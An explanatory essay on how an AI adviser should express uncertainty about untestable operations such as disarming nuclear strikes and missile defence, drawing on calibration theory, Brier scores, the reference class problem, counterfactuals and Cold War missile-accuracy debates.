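# How AI advisers should state uncertainty about operations that can never be tested

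## What makes an operation untestable, and what an adviser is asked about it

An untestable operation is one that nobody can try as a whole under real conditions before carrying it out, although engineers may test many of its parts. The best-known examples come from nuclear strategy, such as an attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons, or a missile defence that has never been used against a real attack. A leader considering such an operation may ask an AI adviser how likely it is to work. An AI adviser here means an AI system that gives estimates or recommendations to the person who makes the decision.

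Nikita Lalwani, a former White House director for technology and national security, described such a case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026, where she appeared with Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Someone tells the president that an AI system can locate all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president must decide whether to accept the claim or suspect a flaw in the system and, if he accepts it, whether he is certain enough to attack. Lalwani said these are "not capabilities that can be tested in advance". She also doubted that anyone could honestly reach 100%, since that would require certainty of having seen through every decoy and disguise. Even if the president knew every location, he would still have to judge whether an attack would succeed.

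### Disarming strikes, second strikes and missile defence

A disarming strike is an attack meant to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons before the enemy can use them. Lalwani and Winter-Levy call this a "splendid first strike," a Cold War phrase. The main obstacle is second-strike capability, a state's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. If both sides have it, the expectation of devastating retaliation deters each from striking first. This logic, known as mutual assured destruction, has limited conflict between the great powers since the late 1950s, according to *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026).

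States work hard to protect the capability. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks that move from one hiding place to the next. A disarming strike would have to disable all of an enemy's forces at nearly the same time. Winter-Levy says a single submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so missing even one submarine could be catastrophic for the attacker.

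A missile defence system has to detect incoming missiles and destroy them in flight with interceptors. It has half an hour or less to do this, because that is how long a land-based missile takes to travel between the United States and Russia or China. Lalwani thinks the American system would probably stop a lone intercontinental missile, but that its hit rate would fall dramatically against a barrage. Attackers can also send decoys along with the warheads, and decoys often cost much less than interceptors. A country planning a disarming strike might still count on its missile defence to stop any surviving missiles fired in return, even though neither the strike nor the defence can be tested.

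### Why nobody can rehearse the whole

Fully testing a disarming strike would mean carrying it out and exploding nuclear weapons on another state's territory, hundreds or possibly thousands of them by Winter-Levy's estimate. Smaller trials leave out part of what the leader wants to know, and several are also dangerous.

Winter-Levy's clearest example is malicious code meant to disable the networks that carry a government's orders to its nuclear forces. The attacker cannot test the code on the real networks, because the defender might mistake the test for the start of a disarming strike. Keeping hidden access to the networks for later use is similarly dangerous, since the defender may discover it and retaliate. The attacker can therefore test the code only on a virtual or physical copy. The copy contains only what its builders know about the networks, which will be little because governments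 keep few things more secret.

Repeating the test does not solve this problem. Suppose the code works in 50 runs out of 50 on the copy. The builders think there is a 60% chance that the copy matches the real network in the respects that matter, and a 20% chance that the code would work even if it does not match. If the code is certain to work when the copy matches, the estimate for the real network is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Another thousand successful runs would leave it at 0.68, because they give no information about whether the copy matches. Only contact with the real network could provide that information, and it could be out of date a week later if the defender patches the network.

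The need for secrecy is another obstacle to testing. A rehearsal big enough to be informative may show the other side what is coming, and many countermeasures are cheap. Defenders can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or drive the real ones faster. Winter-Levy observes that an advance in how AI processes intelligence a state already collects could stay almost invisible to its rivals, which would account for much of its value. A demonstration would reveal the advance, and the attacker would be left with good evidence about conditions that the test itself had changed.

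The enemy's behaviour during the attack can't be tested either. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation, but no exercise by a foreign military can establish what it says or what the commander would do after reading it. The Soviet Union had Perimeter, a system designed to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* notes that scholars still disagree about how it worked and whether Moscow ever fully deployed it. Estimating the chance that an attack on a command network would succeed would require a guess about arrangements like these.

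The same limit applies to a state's knowledge of its own side. Shanahan (2025), a lieutenant general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that no current model or simulation can capture the whole American nuclear command enterprise during a real crisis, and calls exercises and wargames "crucial, yet insufficient". He is writing about his own government's systems, which it can inspect, and an outsider modelling a rival's systems has far less information.

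Not everyone expects second-strike capability to hold. Pimpale argues that a large lead in AI could undo the balance, and Winter-Levy concedes that very fast progress might leave one side temporarily exposed before it can adapt. The strategist Edward Geist takes nearly the opposite view. As Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarises it, AI may help the side that hides and deceives, and so add to the fog of war. They disagree about how likely a disarming strike would be to succeed, but in either case the attacker cannot rehearse it. If Geist is right, the defender can also try to distort the evidence on which the attacker bases its estimate.

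### Three kinds of missing record

Untestable operations differ in how much they leave an adviser to go on.

Some operations, such as disarming a nuclear-armed rival, have never been attempted. The United States had nuclear weapons before the Soviet Union did but, as Winter-Levy recalls, did not act on the advantage, so that period provides no outcome to study. Militaries fly aircraft and launch missiles all the time, so those parts of a disarming strike have a record. But some steps that the whole strike depends on, such as running the code on the real network, have no record.

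Other operations have been attempted exactly once. Winter-Levy mentions Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields with weapons that it had smuggled deep into the country. The attack worked, and that single success is some evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from few trials, gives (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s successes in n trials, provided that every possible chance of success seemed equally plausible beforehand. With no trials the estimate is 1/2, and after one success it is 2/3. The formula also assumes that the next attempt resembles the last one, which is a poor assumption here because Russia now knows about the tactic.

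Missile defence has a long test record, but it covers the parts of the system, not how they work together against an opponent. Crews can fire an interceptor at a practice target, measure how well a radar tracks it, and do both again next year. They cannot stage an attack by hundreds of missiles that an enemy has disguised as it sees fit. Some of the data may also be unreliable. Winter-Levy warns that rivals who expect to be watched could alter their own missile tests to mislead an AI system that learns from those tests.

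Early-warning systems are an unusual case of this. They run every day, so they have a long record of days without an attack, along with a few false alarms. In 1983 the Soviet system Oko reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. An analyst can use such a record to estimate how often the system raises a false alarm, but not how often it would miss a real attack, because no such attack has ever happened. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that, for the same reason, developers would have to train any early-warning AI on simulated attacks.

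### What militaries ask of AI now

*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that the Pentagon's AI effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, while nuclear operations are still "clearly taking a back seat". American early warning already uses semi-automated systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) says that how to bring AI into nuclear command is an increasingly relevant question now that the United States is modernising those systems.

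AI advisers are already at work elsewhere in the American military. Palantir's Maven Smart System merges intelligence and other data for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began. Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June, continuously scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but does not select or strike targets on its own, according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. GenAI.mil, a platform for more ordinary work, offers several commercial chatbots and had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).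 The Department of War says one of the chatbots, ChatGPT Mil, is for unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration.

These systems come closest to judging an operation when they draft courses of action, the alternative plans that a staff presents to a commander. In 2025 the US Air Force had AI tools do this for a simulated battle. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the tools took less than a minute and that the best reached 97% "viability and tactical validity". People took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their options passed. Richards and Arrington's *The Machine Staff* (2026) adds that the vendor behind the 97% had cleaned up the data before its software received the problem, and that the trial was only a two-week sprint.

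The 97% figure measures how the plans did on a feasibility check, given such things as fuel and the mix of forces. A commander could easily mistake it for the chance that the plan will work. The plans were part of a simulation, and none was tested against an enemy. The simulation could not fully include the weather, so people added airfield closures and delays by hand.

Advice of this kind could reach a nuclear decision indirectly. Shanahan expects the output of targeting systems and chatbots to feed into assessments that reach nuclear decision-makers, who may not know that AI contributed to them. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

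### What the adviser's number means

Suppose a president asks an AI adviser whether a disarming strike on an enemy with 300 weapons would work, and the adviser answers "95%". This could mean that the strike would destroy about 285 of the weapons and leave 15, or that it has a 95% chance of destroying all 300. A hurried listener might not notice which one the adviser means.

Strategists disagree about which of these events to ask about. The prevailing academic view is that anything short of near-certain, complete success is pointless, because even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. The rival school, known as damage limitation, has long shaped American policy and sees a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Winter-Levy calls this a political question rather than a technological one. An adviser can't settle it, but has to know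 which event the leader means before giving a probability. How sure the leader should be before acting is a separate question.

Once the event is clear, its probability is a degree of belief, because an operation that will happen once or never has no long-run frequency. Giving it a 70% probability of success means being as confident that it will succeed as that a ball drawn at random from an urn of 70 red balls and 30 white ones will be red.

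Ordinary forecasts also express degrees of belief, but people can check them because they resolve on a date. If the question is whether a central bank will raise its interest rate by 30 June, everybody can know the answer on 1 July. After a few hundred such questions, an examiner can measure the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match frequencies. About 90% of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 90% turn out true. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, somebody who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

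The Brier score also gives credit for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability stated for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives three events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, and only the first happens. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and their average is 0.18. A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25.

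The difference is squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by saying what they believe. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and says p, should expect a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q. A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The absolute difference between p and o lacks the property. Someone who believes 70% should expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so developers who trained an AI adviser on the absolute difference would be rewarding it for exaggeration.

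All of these checks need the outcome, o. For an untestable operation, the outcome is missing when the leader needs the advice, and it may stay missing. The adviser is asked what would happen if the leader gave the order. If the adviser's estimate is low enough to persuade the leader not to give the order, nobody will ever be able to score that estimate.

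## Whether a probability can be right or wrong when the outcome is never seen

If nobody can ever score the adviser's estimate, a sceptic may reply that the adviser shouldn't give one. The argument runs as follows:

1. A probability is good only if it is calibrated.
2. Nobody can judge calibration without many outcomes.
3. An untestable operation has one outcome, or none.
4. So no probability that an adviser gives for an untestable operation is good or bad.

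The sceptic has a point about calibration. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calls a group of forecasts calibrated when their probabilities add up to the number of events that happen. Ten forecasts of 90% add up to nine, so they are calibrated if nine of the ten events happen. A single forecast of 90% adds up to 0.9, but the number of events must be 0 or 1, so a single forecast can be calibrated only if it is 0% or 100%. Höltgen isn't a sceptic, but he holds that the purpose of probabilities is to predict such totals. A leader deciding about one strike has no total to predict.

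Leaders still use such numbers. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) recalls an interview that Barack Obama gave shortly after American troops killed Osama bin Laden in 2011. Obama called the decision "a 55/45 situation", because nobody could say definitively that bin Laden was there. Bin Laden was there, so an adviser who had said 95% would have a Brier score of 0.0025 on that one question, against 0.2025 for an adviser who had said 55%. But the first adviser would get the same score whether they had better reasons or were overconfident and lucky.

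A common reply to the sceptic is that a 90% chance means success in about 900 of 1,000 imagined strikes. Dawid finds this closer to science fiction than to science, because nobody can observe any history except the one that happens. The philosopher Alan Hájek, in *Fifteen arguments against hypothetical frequentism*, also rejects it as an account of what probability is. Dawid does accept imagined futures as an aid to understanding. A leader may find a 90% chance easier to understand from a picture of 100 possible futures with the ten failures in a different colour. But the picture only displays the number and gives no reason to prefer 90% to 60%.

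### Coherence and evidence

Aside from poor calibration, a probability can be bad because it contradicts the adviser's other probabilities. Suppose an adviser gives an 80% probability that a strike will find every enemy launcher, and an 85% probability that it will find and destroy every launcher. The strike can't find and destroy every launcher without finding them all, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. These probabilities are incoherent, meaning that they violate the laws of probability.

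Dawid sets out the usual test for coherence in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). A person's probabilities are coherent if no combination of bets that the person regards as fair is certain to lose money. The adviser in the example should regard it as fair to buy, for $85, a ticket that pays $100 if the strike destroys every launcher, and to sell, for $80, a ticket that pays $100 if the strike finds every launcher. If the strike destroys them all, the two payouts cancel and the adviser loses $5. If the strike finds them all but leaves some standing, the adviser loses $105. If it doesn't find them all, neither ticket pays and the adviser again loses $5. The adviser loses money in every case, so a critic can show that its probabilities are incoherent without waiting for a strike.

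Coherence rules out very little, though. In a comment printed with Dawid's paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane describes a person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. These beliefs are coherent but bad, because they ignore what people know about weather.

Probabilities for untestable operations should also be judged by how well they fit the evidence. For the malicious code tested on a copy of the enemy's network, the evidence supported an estimate of 68%. An adviser that raised this to 95% after more successful runs on the same copy would be making a mistake, even if the code later worked.

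Careful analysts could still disagree about the 60% chance that the copy matches the real network. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that this is the real difficulty with single cases. Calling a probability a degree of belief does not settle which objective considerations should constrain it. In the example, the evidence is enough to reject 95% but may not be enough to choose between 68% and 60%.

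### What Dawid's theorem shows

Dawid proved a theorem in 1982 that resembles the claim that coherent forecasters are always calibrated, but is weaker. If the stronger claim were true, the adviser could meet the sceptic's standard without any outcomes.

His forecaster states a probability of rain each evening for the following day. The forecaster knows all the earlier outcomes and works from one coherent set of beliefs. Somebody then picks test days by any rule that doesn't depend on whether it rains on the day in question. The rule could pick every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a wet one. Among the test days up to day k, let πₖ be the average forecast and pₖ the proportion on which it rained. The theorem is that the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that, if the number of test days grows without limit, pₖ − πₖ shrinks to zero.

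So coherent forecasters must be certain that they will be calibrated, but they may be wrong. Kadane's believer in odd-numbered days is also certain of being calibrated, and will probably be proved wrong within a week. Oakes (1985) showed that every forecasting system is miscalibrated in some possible world. In the world he constructs, events to which the forecaster gives a 90% probability happen only 10% of the time.

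Dawid thought the result counted against coherence. Suppose the forecaster names a temperature each day, believing that the next day's maximum is equally likely to be above or below it, and that after 100 days the maximum has been above it 80 times. By the forecaster's own beliefs, the probability of 80 or more is less than one in a billion. Most people would conclude that their forecasts were too low and raise them. But a coherent forecaster has already ruled out being miscalibrated, so they cannot learn from the evidence that they are. Dawid concluded that people should treat their own probabilities as provisional and revise them when they plainly fail, even though this is incoherent.

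Kadane was less troubled, noting that no finite run of days contradicts a claim about an infinite one, and that nobody could really decide in advance how to respond to every possible future discovery. Dawid added that the problem would be harmless for a constructed system, such as a medical diagnosis program, because its users never thought it infallible and can modify or discard it. An AI adviser is also a constructed system, but its users can detect its failures only on questions whose outcomes they can see.

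The theorem also assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making the next forecast. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, studied forecasting without this feedback. They found that a coherent forecaster who regards a set of events as interchangeable expects to be calibrated on them only if they also seem independent.

Forecasts about untestable operations may well fail this condition. Suppose ten planned operations all depend on one assumption about how well sensors can recognise decoys, and the adviser gives that assumption a 90% probability. If it is true, all ten operations will succeed, and if it is false, all ten will fail. Each operation therefore has a 90% probability of success, which is coherent and fits the evidence. Yet the success rate will be either 100% or 0%, so the adviser knows beforehand that it cannot be 90%.

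### Borrowing a record from other questions

A strike has at most one outcome, but the adviser also answers other questions. *The calibration question* (1984) argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event, and treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion. Dawid likewise notes that calibration doesn't require repeated trials under constant conditions. In some calibration studies, the same person answered questions about things as different as the height of the Eiffel Tower and the freezing point of mercury.

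On this view, the sceptic was wrong to look for outcomes only in the operation itself, because an AI adviser's probabilities could be checked on thousands of other questions about elections, shipping or weapons tests. If nine in ten of the events it gives a 90% chance happen, a leader has some evidence about how far to trust its 90% estimate for a strike.

But someone has to decide which other questions to count. Suppose the adviser has given 90% to 1,000 events and 900 of them happened, exactly matching its forecasts. Of the 950 everyday events, 874 happened (92%). The other 50 forecasts were about military operations of a kind nobody had tried before, and only 26 of those succeeded (52%). A disarming strike resembles these operations more than the everyday events. It resembles first-time operations against a nuclear power even more, but the record contains none of those.

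To estimate the probability of one case from a frequency, somebody must choose a class of cases to count, and the case belongs to many classes with different frequencies. This is called the reference class problem. A broad class has plenty of data but includes many cases unlike the one at hand, while a narrow class may have no data at all. Angelina Jolie's doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, and Höltgen presumes that the number came from statistics on women with the same faulty gene. Doctors who also sorted the women by age or family history might have told her a different number, also based on statistics.

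In 2007 Hájek argued that the reference class problem arises under every major interpretation of probability. Treating the adviser's number as a degree of belief doesn't avoid it, because the adviser still has to decide which frequencies should guide the belief.

The problem also limits how much reassurance a leader can take from a good record. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that calibrating risk scores within groups makes the same score mean the same thing for everybody, as its defenders claim, only if the groups are the right reference classes. Someone who knew the right classes could look up the frequency for each person directly and would not need the assurance that calibration offers. Similarly, a leader who knew which past operations were truly like the planned strike could use the success rate of those operations and ignore the adviser's record.

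A record is more useful for exposing a bad adviser. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that although we can't measure the probability of an individual event, we can measure the average outcome over a large class of events and compare it with a model's predictions. If the two disagree, the model is wrong. The adviser above expected 45 of the 50 first-time operations to succeed, but only 26 did. If the operations were independent, bad luck could hardly explain a gap that large, so the leader should also distrust the adviser's 90% estimate for the strike.

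An adviser could pass calibration tests on every large class of cases that anyone checked and still be badly wrong about one strike. *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* (2020) shows that, without further assumptions, no test on data can verify that a deterministic forecaster (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) is calibrated for every individual case.

Unequal stakes make this problem worse. Calibration concerns how many events will happen, not which ones, so Höltgen argues that it is useful only to someone who cares equally about each, such as a gambler who bets the same amount every time. Suppose an adviser gives a 90% chance of success to each of 100 proposals, of which 99 are minor and one is a disarming strike. If the adviser is calibrated, ten will fail. The adviser is equally calibrated whether or not the strike is one of the ten, but to the leader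 this matters more than everything else on the list.

Höltgen proves that a decision-maker can predict the total benefit of a set of choices if the forecasts are calibrated separately within each group of events that matter equally. The strike matters far more than any other decision the leader will ever make, so it is the only event in its group. The frequency in a group of one event is either 0% or 100%, so a forecast of 90% cannot be calibrated there.

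### Whether "it would have worked" can be true

Suppose the leader decides against the strike. Years later, one former official insists it would have worked and another insists it would not. It isn't obvious that either is right.

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* retells two stories about a coin that the philosopher Robert Stalnaker compared. In the first, somebody tosses the coin and a thief runs off with it before anyone sees how it landed. One friend is sure that it landed heads and another is sure that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for this belief, but one of them is correct. A strike whose results never reach the leader is like this coin. In the second story, the thief takes the coin before the toss, and the friends argue about how it would have landed. Here there seems to be no fact that would make either of them right. A strike that the leader never orders is like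 this second coin.

Sentences such as "if the leader had ordered the strike, it would have worked" are counterfactuals. Hájek's *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* sets out and criticises the standard theories, which explain counterfactuals using possible worlds, or complete ways that things might have been. For Stalnaker, the sentence is true if the strike works in the most similar world to ours in which the leader orders it. David Lewis doubted that there is always a single most similar world. On his account, the sentence is true if some world in which the leader orders the strike and it works is more similar to ours than any world in which the leader orders it and it fails.

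Hájek objects that "if the leader had ordered the strike" is too unspecific, because the leader could have ordered it on Tuesday or Wednesday, with one enemy submarine at sea or two. Lewis gives the example of the composers Bizet and Verdi. If they had been compatriots, nothing settles whether both would have been French or both Italian.

Hájek argues that if the outcome would have been a matter of chance, it is false that the strike would have worked, however good the odds were. Suppose a chance of 90% or more were enough to make "it would have worked" true, and take 29 independent operations that nobody carried out, each with a 90% chance of working. Each of them would have worked, so all 29 would have worked. But the chance that all 29 work is 0.9²⁹, or about 5%, so the chance that at least one fails is about 95%. By the same rule, at least one would have failed, which contradicts the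 conclusion that all 29 would have worked. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the same contradiction arises with more operations. Hájek's own example is a coin with a one-in-a-million chance of tails, tossed 100 million times.

Other philosophers disagree with this conclusion. In *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, Stefánsson (2017) proposes that there are basic facts about what would have happened, which make such sentences true even when chance is involved. Hájek rejects these facts in *Contra counterfactism*. If they exist, the two officials could be right or wrong, but Stefánsson accepts that nobody can observe them, so they would not help anyone score the adviser.

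If Hájek is correct, an adviser that took "would it work?" literally should answer no to almost every proposal, including excellent ones. A leader wants to know something else. Hájek suggests replacing similarity with objective chance, which doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. The sentence "if the leader had ordered the strike, it is 70% probable that it would have worked" is then true if the chance of success given the order was 70% shortly before the decision, even if the leader never gave the order.

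If the operation has a true chance of success, the adviser's probability can be wrong even if nobody can show it, so the sceptic's conclusion would be false. For example, saying 90% when the chance is 70% adds (0.9 − 0.7)², or 0.04, to the adviser's expected Brier score, whether or not anyone finds out.

Some writers doubt that such chances exist. Höltgen thinks that even supposedly objective probabilities depend on a model, and Dawid saw no need for a "true" probability of rain. The malicious code shows a more practical difficulty, which is that the best answer the evidence allows can be certain to differ from the objective chance. Whether the copy matches the real network was settled before the leader had to decide, so the objective chance that the code works is 100% if it matches and 20% if it does not. Yet 68% is the best answer for an adviser that cannot tell which is the case. Its expected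 squared distance from the true chance is 0.6 × 0.32² + 0.4 × 0.48², or about 0.15, compared with 0.26 for an answer of 100% and 0.38 for an answer of 20%.

### How much one outcome can show

Now suppose the leader does order the operation and it works. This is some evidence that the adviser was right to say 90%, and reliability engineers have a way to calculate how much. They use it to work out what they can conclude when every item passes a test.

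If each trial succeeds with probability R, and the trials are independent, then n trials all succeed with probability Rⁿ. Engineers who want to support a reliability of R at 95% confidence choose n large enough that a system no better than R would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. This means that Rⁿ ≤ 0.05, or

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For a reliability of 90%, the formula gives 28.4, so the engineers need 29 successes in a row. They need 299 for 99% and 2,995 for 99.9%. The 99.9% example comes from the documentation for `reliability`, a software library for engineers.

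| Successes in a row, with no failures | Reliability supported at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

The 95% describes how demanding the test is, and engineers can choose another value. The standards organisation ASTM (2022) lists 99%, 95%, 90% and 63.2% as common choices. A test plan may also allow some failures, but then it needs more trials. Supporting 90% reliability takes 29 trials with no failures and 46 with one. According to Electronics Cooling's *A Failure to Fail* (2025), the people who pay for tests generally don't want to continue them well beyond what a component needs to qualify.

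One success supports a lower limit of only 5% on reliability. Laplace's rule of succession gives 67% after one success, which does not conflict with this because it is a best estimate. One success also gives little support to the adviser's 90% under Laplace's assumption that every chance of success was equally plausible beforehand. It raises the probability that the true chance is 90% or higher from 10% to only 19%.

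A failure is stronger evidence than a success, but it is still far from decisive, because an operation with a true 90% chance of success fails one time in ten. Suppose one adviser gave an operation a 90% chance of success, another gave it 50%, and the leader trusted them equally. A success is 1.8 times as probable if the first adviser is right, so it would raise the leader's confidence in that adviser from 50% to 64%. A failure is five times as probable if the second is right, so it would lower confidence in the first from 50% to 17%.

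A single failure counts more heavily against a more extreme estimate. If an adviser says it is 100% certain that a system has located every enemy weapon, one missed weapon proves the estimate wrong. Success would not prove it right, because an adviser who said 80% would also have thought success likely.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are the same kind of event as the real operation. Twenty-nine hits in a row on practice targets support a claim of 90% reliability against practice targets, but they don't support the same claim about a real attack.

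## Why tests of the parts do not give the odds for the whole

Suppose engineers have tested every part of an operation thousands of times and know exactly how reliable each one is. They still can't calculate the probability that the whole operation will work, because that also depends on whether the parts tend to fail together, which testing them separately doesn't show.

### Independence and common-cause failure

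Suppose an operation consists of 100 tasks, each 99% reliable, and all of them must succeed. Two tasks are independent if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. If all 100 are independent, their probabilities of success multiply, so the operation succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

Now suppose that every task relies on the same time signal, which fails 1% of the time, and that nothing else goes wrong. Each task is still 99% reliable, so testing the tasks separately would give the same results as before. But the tasks now all fail at the same time, so the operation succeeds 99% of the time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault makes many parts fail together.

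The operation could also be certain to fail. This would happen if each task had its own crew and the crews took turns resting, one each day. An inspector who visited any one crew on random days would find it ready 99% of the time, but the 100 crews would never all be ready on the same day.

These cases mark the limits of what the separate reliabilities can tell anyone. If the reliabilities are p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and nobody knows how the failures are related, then

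max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet bounds. The upper bound holds because the operation can't succeed more often than its least reliable task. The lower bound holds because the chance that at least one task fails can't exceed the sum of the tasks' separate chances of failure, which here is 100 × 1%, or 100%. So the operation's chance of success could be anywhere from 0% to 99%. With only ten such tasks, the range would be 90% to 99%, and the assumption of independence would matter much less.

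A shared fault worsens the odds when one success is enough, whereas it improved them in the time signal example because every task had to succeed. Suppose a defender fires four interceptors at one incoming missile, and each has a 60% chance of hitting it. If the shots are independent, all four miss with probability 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, so the defence works 97% of the time.

There may also be a fault that defeats all four interceptors, such as a software error that sends them all towards a decoy. If this fault has a 15% chance of occurring and each shot still hits 60% of the time overall, each shot must hit 0.6/0.85, or 71%, of the time when the fault is absent. The defence then works with probability 0.85 × (1 − 0.29⁴), or 84%. The missile is six times as likely to get through as it would be if the shots were independent, although tests of single interceptors would show a 60% hit rate in both cases.

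Extra interceptors don't help much either. Ten independent shots would stop the missile 99.99% of the time, but with the shared fault, no number of interceptors can raise the figure above 85%. An AI adviser that multiplies the results of separate tests assumes that there is no such fault, even if nobody has looked for one.

### The dispute over missile accuracy

An argument about shared errors arose in the late 1970s, when American officials feared that the Soviet Union could destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. The fear was based on estimates of Soviet missiles' accuracy, and both countries derived such estimates largely from test flights.

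Many missiles fired at one point land in a scatter. The usual measure of the scatter is the circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the average point of impact that contains half of the landings. The distance from that average point to the target is the bias. A missile type can have a small scatter and a large bias, like a rifle with a bent sight.

Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, explained why bias matters so much in a large attack. If an error varies at random from one warhead to the next, an attack with 2,000 warheads contains 2,000 trials of it, and the average will be close to what the planners expect. But an error that is the same for every warhead gets only one trial, so using more warheads does not average it out. A wrong map position, a poor model of gravity along the route or a steady wind over the target area could shift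 a whole group of warheads in the same direction.

Test flights couldn't show how large the bias would be in a war, because they followed different paths from wartime flights. The United States fired its test missiles west from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, while the Soviet Union fired east towards Kamchatka. In a war, both would have fired north. The physicist Richard Garwin told The New York Review of Books in 1980 that engineers could adjust a missile until its test shots landed in the right area, but that the bias changed with every new model or path. He said nobody had ever calculated the change beforehand.

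As defence secretary in 1974, James Schlesinger had made much the same point in secret testimony that the government later declassified. He told senators that the United States could "never know what degrees of accuracy would be achieved in the real world". An Air Force colonel answering for the Pentagon in 1980 disagreed, telling The New York Review of Books that variations in gravity and the atmosphere were "unimportant if we have done our homework right".

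Bunn and Tsipis tried to calculate how much such doubts would change the estimates. They started with a 63% chance that one Soviet warhead of the most feared type would destroy a silo. Two independent warheads would then have an 86% chance (1 − 0.37²) of destroying it, the kind of figure that alarmed the public. If only 75% of missiles worked, the chance for each warhead would fall to 47% and the chance for two would fall to 72%, close to the figure that the American Joint Chiefs of Staff were using. They then added other problems, including the effect of earlier explosions on later warheads, which nobody had tested.

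| Assumptions, each added to those above | Silos destroyed, no bias | Silos destroyed, large bias |
|---|---|---|
| Every missile works | 86% | 63% |
| 75% of missiles work | 72% | 50% |
| Mild interference between warheads | 65% | 45% |
| Other factors 10% to 25% worse than expected | 45% | 31% |

They accepted that everything was unlikely to go wrong at once, and they used their own judgement to set the size of each setback. They concluded that an attack would probably destroy between 50% and 90% of the silos, and called it "grotesquely misleading" to quote a result to two significant figures without mentioning the uncertainty. Even at 90%, 100 of the 1,000 American silos would have survived, along with all the submarines at sea.

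Their argument also depended on the missiles of the time having little accuracy to spare. They calculated that missiles twice as accurate would destroy more than 80% of the silos even if several things went badly. So an estimate can still be useful when a condition is untested, if the margin is large enough to cover the error.

The colonel's confidence and Garwin's doubts fit a pattern that the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in his history of missile guidance, called the "certainty trough". The people who design and test a technology have doubts about it because they know its weaknesses. People far from the work, or opposed to it, have doubts because they distrust the institutions behind it. The people in between, who support the programme and use its results but do not produce them, are the most certain.

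A story retold in The New York Review of Books shows how this certainty can arise. When Brigadier General Arthur Cruikshank took charge of the Minuteman II missile programme in 1966, his briefers assured him that it had no problems. In January 1967 he admitted at a Pentagon meeting that about 40% of the new missiles were out of action because their guidance systems had failed. The repair crews had presumably known about the failures long before this news reached the people who relied on briefings.

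MacKenzie's trough is a qualitative sketch, and the doubters at either end of it may be wrong. But an AI adviser that relied mainly on briefings and programme summaries about a weapon would be learning from the most confident group.

### What instrumented flights can reveal

Test engineers had a better reply to Garwin than the colonel did. Garwin's objection is strongest if engineers learn from a test flight only how far the missile landed from its target, an approach they call "shoot and score". *Incorporation of Non-Destructive Centrifuge Tests into Missile Guidance Assessment*, by Payne and Feltquate, describes a different approach, which the US Navy used for its submarine-launched Trident II missile.

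The Navy used satellites to track each test missile in flight, and engineers compared its true position and speed with those its guidance system had computed. They could use the differences at many moments to infer the small errors that had caused them, such as a slight bias in a gyroscope. These errors do not depend on the missile's route, so the engineers could estimate them by combining data from flights over different routes.

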